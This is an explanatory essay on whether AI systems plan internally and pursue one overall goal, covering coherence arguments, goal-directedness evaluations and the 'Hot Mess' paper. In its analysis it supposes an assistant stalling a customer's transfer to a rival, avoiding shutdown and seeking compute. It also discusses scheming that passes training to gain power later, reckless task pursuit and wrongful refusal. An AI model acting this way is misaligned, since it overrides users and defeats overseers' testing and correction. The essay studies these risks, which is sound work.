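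Finally, the researchers set new tasks with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that had access to the future with a policy that had access only to the past, and trained it with reinforcement learning to choose controllers. The policy reached a high success rate in both environments.

A standard method that adjusted the sequence model's individual actions still failed after a million attempts. Its random variations completed a task only about once in a million tries, so it had almost no successes to learn from. Choosing whole subgoals makes a chance success much more likely, as well-chosen skills do for other reinforcement learning agents.

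Three other comparison methods also failed. The first was CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method. The second used a metacontroller that had to choose again at every step, and it succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve. In the third, the metacontroller and the sequence model learned together from the start. The metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, much as options can collapse into one when agents learn them directly from reward. Leaving the trained sequence model unchanged seems to have prevented this.

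This is a promising way to get useful subgoals without a person naming them. But the experts in the data were already moving from one coloured location to the next, so the data contained the subgoals from the start. Kobayashi and colleagues also warn that their setting was controlled, and they didn't test the method on a language model. They defined the reward, as in other reinforcement learning, so the system learned how to reach a goal but not which goal to adopt.

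### Planning in the scaffold, the model or the training

An agent's planning can come from its scaffold, from the model inside it, or from subgoals practised in training. Comparisons of whole scaffolds rarely separate these sources. Jung and Son (*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, 2026) tried to measure what the language model still contributes when ordinary code handles most of the task. They used a version of Battleship in which ships occupy 14 squares of an 8×8 board. The agent has 40 shots and 15 questions, and some of the information it receives is wrong.

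They built the scaffold in layers. The first keeps 500 guesses about where the ships are and fires at the square that is most likely to contain one. The second looks one step ahead, estimates how much each possible shot or question would narrow down the ships' positions, and chooses accordingly. The third changes tactics by fixed rules if the agent's predictions keep failing. The last lets a small language model make those changes. For comparison, Jung and Son also had language models play without the scaffold's calculations:

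| Agent | Turns that used a language model | Games won out of 54 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Position estimates only | 0% | 27 |
| With one-step planning | 0% | 40 |
| With fixed rules for changing tactics | 0% | 30 |
| With a language model for changing tactics | 4.3% | 29 |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 16 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 42 |

The planning layer raised the win rate by 24 percentage points without using a language model. The confidence intervals for 27 and 40 wins overlap slightly (37–63% and 61–84%), although Jung and Son report that they don't. A gap of 13 games is still unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less certain. The first agent asked no questions and the second asked about 12 per game, and Jung and Son didn't compare them with an agent that asked as many questions without looking ahead.

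The fall from 40 wins to 30 doesn't show that changing tactics is harmful, because the later versions also had different rules for asking questions and asked only about eight per game. With the same question rules but no changes of tactics, the agent won 31 games. It won one fewer with the fixed rules and one fewer again with the language model, and we can learn very little from differences that small.

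Jung and Son conclude that the language model has only a small remaining role in this scaffold. That is partly because they used a small model and called it only when the code's confidence stayed low. GPT-5 mini won 42 games with no planner, about as many as the planner won with no language model. The same ability can therefore come from code written for one game or from the general training of a model that reasons before it answers. The code takes less compute to run, but as with handwritten planning methods, its author had to understand the task.

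A scaffold that only prompts a model to plan, and contains no planning code, may add less. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses tasks described in ordinary language, each with a hidden formal model that lets a program check every plan and action. The tests gave little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs make language-model systems competent planners. When the systems had to act in the environment instead of submitting a complete plan, every model did worse, and none succeeded more than 40% of the time.

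*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compares planning at run time with what a model learns in training. It presents a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the model's training data, in tasks of up to 15 minutes. Given a command such as "clean the kitchen", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements for it. The movements depend on the camera images, the robot's position and the subtask, so the original command affects them only through the subtask.

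People had labelled the subtasks in the training data. Experts had also guided the robot through household jobs by telling it what to do next, and the model learned from their choices. Black and colleagues tested a version that had trained on the subtasks but went straight from the command to the movements, without writing a subtask first. The full model did best, and this version came second. Stating the subtask helps, but a robot can also benefit from having learned about subtasks without stating them. A system may therefore behave as if it were following a list of steps because people supplied such lists during training.

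"Clean the kitchen" is the closest any of these studies comes to a broad goal, because people disagree about when a kitchen is clean. But Black and colleagues scored the robot roughly by the share of steps it completed. Putting half the dishes in the sink earned about half the marks for that task.

### Looking for a plan behind a broad goal

None of these experiments shows that a network has an internal plan for a broad goal such as "be helpful". The goals in the experiments are easier to check, since a program can verify that a Sokoban puzzle is solved and a pronouncing dictionary can settle most questions about rhyme. Most of the plans were also shorter than being helpful would require, covering a few words or a route across a small board.

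The same kind of experiment would also be difficult to run for helpfulness. To train their probes, Bush and colleagues had to label what the agent later did on each square, and five labels covered every possibility. Nobody has a similar list for helpfulness. Researchers could start with one part of it, such as whether an assistant will ask the traveller to Tokyo about the budget. They could try to predict this from the model's activity just before it answers, then alter that activity and see whether both the question and the sentences leading up to it change.

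If they did, the model would have planned to ask the question, but we still wouldn't know why. The plan might depend on a representation of what would help this traveller, or on a narrower habit of asking about money whenever someone mentions a price. To tell these apart, researchers would need to find activity that affects many kinds of help and show that changing it alters all of them consistently.

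Hanna and Ameisen think researchers could trace the causes of broader actions, such as a refusal or a suggestion, once they have found the pattern of activity for that action. Few studies have done this so far. The models Hanna and Ameisen studied used different mechanisms to choose between "a" and "an" and to write couplets. They expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it most improves their predictions. Finding a plan in one task is therefore weak evidence of a planner that works for any goal.

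## Is a capable system steered by one overall goal?

A system could behave as if it planned towards one overall goal even if researchers never find a plan for that goal inside it. Some AI safety researchers expect this of any sufficiently capable system. They argue that inconsistent aims waste effort, and that the system, its developers or its competitors will tend to remove that waste. This gives some reason to expect capable systems to become more consistent, but it doesn't show that each will have a single final goal. In the tests so far, most language models didn't fully use their abilities even when pursuing simple goals that could be scored exactly.

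### The argument from consistent preferences

Suppose an agent has a ticket for Monday's flight. It prefers Wednesday's flight to Monday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's, and Monday's to Tuesday's, and it will pay $10 for each change. After three changes, it is back on Monday's flight and has lost $30. An agent that ranked the flights in a consistent order couldn't lose money this way.

Outcomes are usually uncertain, so an agent also has to weigh chances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average utility. If reaching the hospital before the operation has a utility of 10 and missing it has a utility of 0, a flight with a 90% chance of arriving in time has an average utility of 9.

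Such arguments are called coherence arguments. People apply them to AI by adding that a very capable system would notice and correct any inconsistency we could exploit, so it would look to us like an agent that maximises average utility. This can make the utility function seem like the system's final goal, and everything the system does seem like a means to it.

Suppose a travel company has trained an assistant to be helpful, and a customer asks it to transfer their records to a rival company. If the assistant's final goal is to give as much help as it can, it has a reason to stall, because it can't help a customer who has left. It also has reasons to get more computing power and to avoid being switched off, since both would be useful for almost any final goal, including a slightly wrong one.

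### Where the argument fails

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot whose motors follow a long list of random numbers isn't trying to achieve anything, but it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives one point whenever the robot does what it would do anyway, given everything that has happened so far, and no points for anything else. If the list makes the robot twitch left, right and left, that sequence earns three points and any other earns fewer.

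The argument fails at the step from "we can describe this system as maximising a utility function" to "this system pursues a goal". The theorem doesn't restrict what an agent may have preferences about, so the utility function can be about the agent's own movements instead of their results. The flight example assumes that the agent cares only about which ticket it ends up with, but a passenger who enjoyed changing flights would have bought three changes for $30. Similarly, Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may simply have wanted a trip.

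A coherence argument therefore needs a further premise, that the system cares about outcomes. Shah thinks that people may well build systems that do, but that we can't derive this premise from the mathematics. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and the pursuit of goals.

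In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests that calling an agent goal-directed should help us predict what it will do in a new situation. For example, two programs might play noughts and crosses equally well, one by searching through the possible continuations of the game and the other by looking up each position in a table. If we reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone. By this standard, we couldn't learn much about the travel assistant's goals from its ordinary bookings, and the request to transfer records to a rival would be a better test.

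### Pressure towards consistency

Grace replies that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. An agent that looks consistent may also have conflicting preferences. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

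In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than they had for $5. If the assistant prefers its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it chooses, even though we could invent a utility function that favours this sequence of purchases.

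Grace describes three ways consistency could spread: an agent may correct itself, its designers or training process may correct it, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. For example, a company that changes its strategy under each of three chief executives wastes work that a steadier company would use. Grace guesses that removing such waste usually makes an agent better at pursuing something close to its existing aims. But the strength of the pressure toward consistency is unknown, and people still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The pressure may also not apply to a system that has tendencies but no preferences.

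A reader commenting on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argues that some people will want agents that are better than they are at achieving goals, and that others will then build their own agents to compete or defend themselves. This is plausible, but customers have many goals of their own and mostly want an agent to achieve those. A firm gains nothing from an accounting agent that also pursues its own project. Competition therefore favours systems that can pursue almost any goal well, and such systems need not have one overall goal.

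### Clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two ways a system might pursue goals. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning, so changing the goal in the slot redirects the whole engine. In a messy system, the direction comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and the system's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and abilities. The difference is one of degree, and Carlsmith suspects people are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but may also take a cookie when passing the jar without having wanted one before.

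Explicit reasoning is more useful when a system faces varied tasks, and habits are more useful when it must act quickly on a limited range of them. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, though the same rules could fail in cryptocurrency trading. Every real system has limited time and training, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain partly messy.

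In a messy system, changing the goals may also affect ability. Carlsmith compares two equally strong and intelligent workers on a factory farm. One is an animal rights advocate who works there to earn money for animal charities, and the other loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion interferes with the work.

If the travel assistant were clean and its final goal were to give as much help as possible, it would stall the transfer and act similarly whenever doing so kept a customer. A messy assistant that had learned to follow reasonable requests would probably make the transfer without considering its own future. Carlsmith thinks a model trained on human feedback could plausibly earn much of its reward through such habits. But the messy assistant's behaviour would be hard to predict if two of its habits conflicted, for instance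 if the records also contained another passenger's passport number.

### Agency in separate parts

An agent needs goals, the ability to act, awareness of its situation, and the ability to plan. Different people or programs can supply these, though we tend to imagine them together because a person has all four. A navigation app plans a route to a destination that the driver chooses. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. In a language-model scaffold, the user may write the goal, while the model plans and tools act and look up information.

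The direction of an agent built this way would depend on how someone had connected its parts. The travel assistant would transfer the records because the customer had just given it that goal, and it would not have to keep any goal from one customer to the next. If its instruction were as broad as "be helpful", it would depend heavily on whichever part made that instruction more specific.

However, the parts may be hard to keep separate. An agent has to know something about its goal to tell which facts matter, such as the time of the father's operation. The planning part might also have aims of its own, as a human adviser can.

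### Planners whose goals depend on context

A proposed design called a context agent has no single ranking of outcomes. It has many contexts, each a simplified model of part of the world with its own situations and actions. The agent makes a plan in one context and picks the first action. If that action is abstract, such as "find a flight", it becomes the goal of another context, where the agent plans in more detail. When the agent reaches an action it can carry out directly, it acts, observes the result, and starts again from the first context.

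One context can also lead back to an earlier one. While looking for a flight to Tokyo, the agent may discover that the traveller's passport has expired, so it switches to renewing the passport. If that requires flying to a consulate, the agent has to look for a flight again, this time to the consulate.

Much of what this agent values lies in its rules for switching contexts. Given the goal "do good", an agent that searched through every possible outcome might pick one that met its definition of good with the least effort but was terrible in other ways. A context agent might go from "do good" to choosing a charitable cause, then to fighting malaria. Given "be helpful", it would choose a familiar kind of help and adopt the goal that went with it. It might miss a better kind of help that nobody had taught it, and an unusual request could put it in the wrong context. For example, if it mistook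 the transfer of records for attempted theft, it would refuse, even though it had no goal of keeping customers.

The design is only a sketch, and would be impractical in its basic form. The agent would also have to learn a great deal from people about which contexts to use and when to switch. Still, the design precisely describes a system that plans competently without one goal that explains all its choices.

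### Do models use their full abilities?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models used their abilities to pursue a goal in their prompt. They defined goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model's goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and the model would reach 17 cm if it used its full abilities. If its towers actually average 16 cm, its score is 0.5, because it gained 1 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

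The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a model could improve its estimate by measuring a block several times. Everitt and colleagues first tested each model on the parts of a task, such as estimating one block's height. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times at each number of blocks (three, four or five).

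Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still didn't use its full abilities.

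A low score doesn't mean that a model has no overall goal. Training may have taught it to favor finishing quickly or writing short answers over accuracy. The test used models from early 2025 and excluded models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the environment's responses. The test also needs a task that divides into parts with measurable results, so it is hard to apply to a goal like "be helpful".

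*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate aims from abilities by also looking inside the agent. It uses probes to look for the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans several steps ahead. Researchers can then check whether a bad move made sense given what the agent believed.

### Are errors consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

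error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers spread around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if the correct answer is 10:

| Equally common answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
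| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks including multiple-choice questions and fixing software bugs. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were less consistent in the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this effect might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can.

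The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions.

RobertM also objects that the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. Suppose one system has an error of 100, half of it from variance, and another has an error of 1, with 0.9 from variance. The second is more "incoherent" (90% compared with 50%), although its answers vary far less. A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for AI safety. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that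 the measure does not distinguish between failures with different causes and remedies.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. In the middle row of the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1 and error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. Like trying several plans, averaging doesn't help once an agent has done something it can't undo.

The name "hot mess" comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who had separate groups of people rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings were subjective, and an animal that can do only a few things has fewer opportunities to look inconsistent.

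None of this settles whether a system has one overall goal. A chess player who loses in a different way each time may still be trying to win every game. The results do suggest that on long, difficult tasks, these models' errors rarely came from consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But the main tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues thought the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry that bias will account for most of the error as models improve. This is a particular concern for a goal like "be helpful", because training rewards only a proxy for it.

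### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One kind of measure compares an agent's behaviour with the best way to achieve a proposed goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards a piece of cheese in a maze scores highly for the goal of getting that piece, but the same movements also fit the goals of getting any food or keeping the food from another mouse. If a second mouse is competing for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and working out the best moves quickly becomes impractical.

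Looking inside the agent doesn't avoid the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

This is weak evidence against looking for goals in a network's activity while it acts, a method that has worked for finding the puzzle-playing agent's plans. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experiments that intervene on a system to test whether it has mechanisms that store information about goals or only appears to have goals. Such an experiment could show that a stored goal affects behaviour, but researchers would still have to decide whether to describe that goal as "book a flight" or "help the traveller".

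Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can have practical uses if researchers state their assumptions, but they prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations. Shah's idea of predicting behaviour in new situations is useful here because it doesn't require one true description of the goal. We can ask which description best predicts what the travel assistant does when a customer wants to leave, when someone is about to switch it off, and when a rival offers better help.

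### What the answer means for AI risk

A well-known argument about AI risk holds that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so even a slightly wrong goal will bring them into conflict with people. The argument assumes that a system plans far ahead and applies the same goal in situations unlike its training. Carlsmith suggests that scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later, may require a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary assistance does. The model would have to be ready to abandon its good habits if it calculated that they no longer served its goal.

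Messy systems can be dangerous too. Carlsmith notes that people are messy and still seek power. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but industrial accidents can also do great harm.

An agent can also do harm by pursuing a narrow task too hard. It may neglect a broad limit, such as "don't damage anything that belongs to someone else," when the task has a clear test of success and the limit does not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes models that pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. We can explain this kind of failure without assuming that the agent made a long-range plan to achieve a broad goal.

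Which of these accounts is right affects how much developers can learn from testing. If an assistant has a hidden final goal, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, because it may be behaving well to pass. If it relies on habits, the tests are more informative, but mainly about situations similar to the ones tested. If its errors vary from one attempt to the next, developers have to repeat each test many times. For a failure that happens on average once in 50 attempts, developers who run the test only 30 times have about a 55% chance of missing it. Developers don't need to know which account is right to limit what an agent can do, for example by requiring approval before it spends money.
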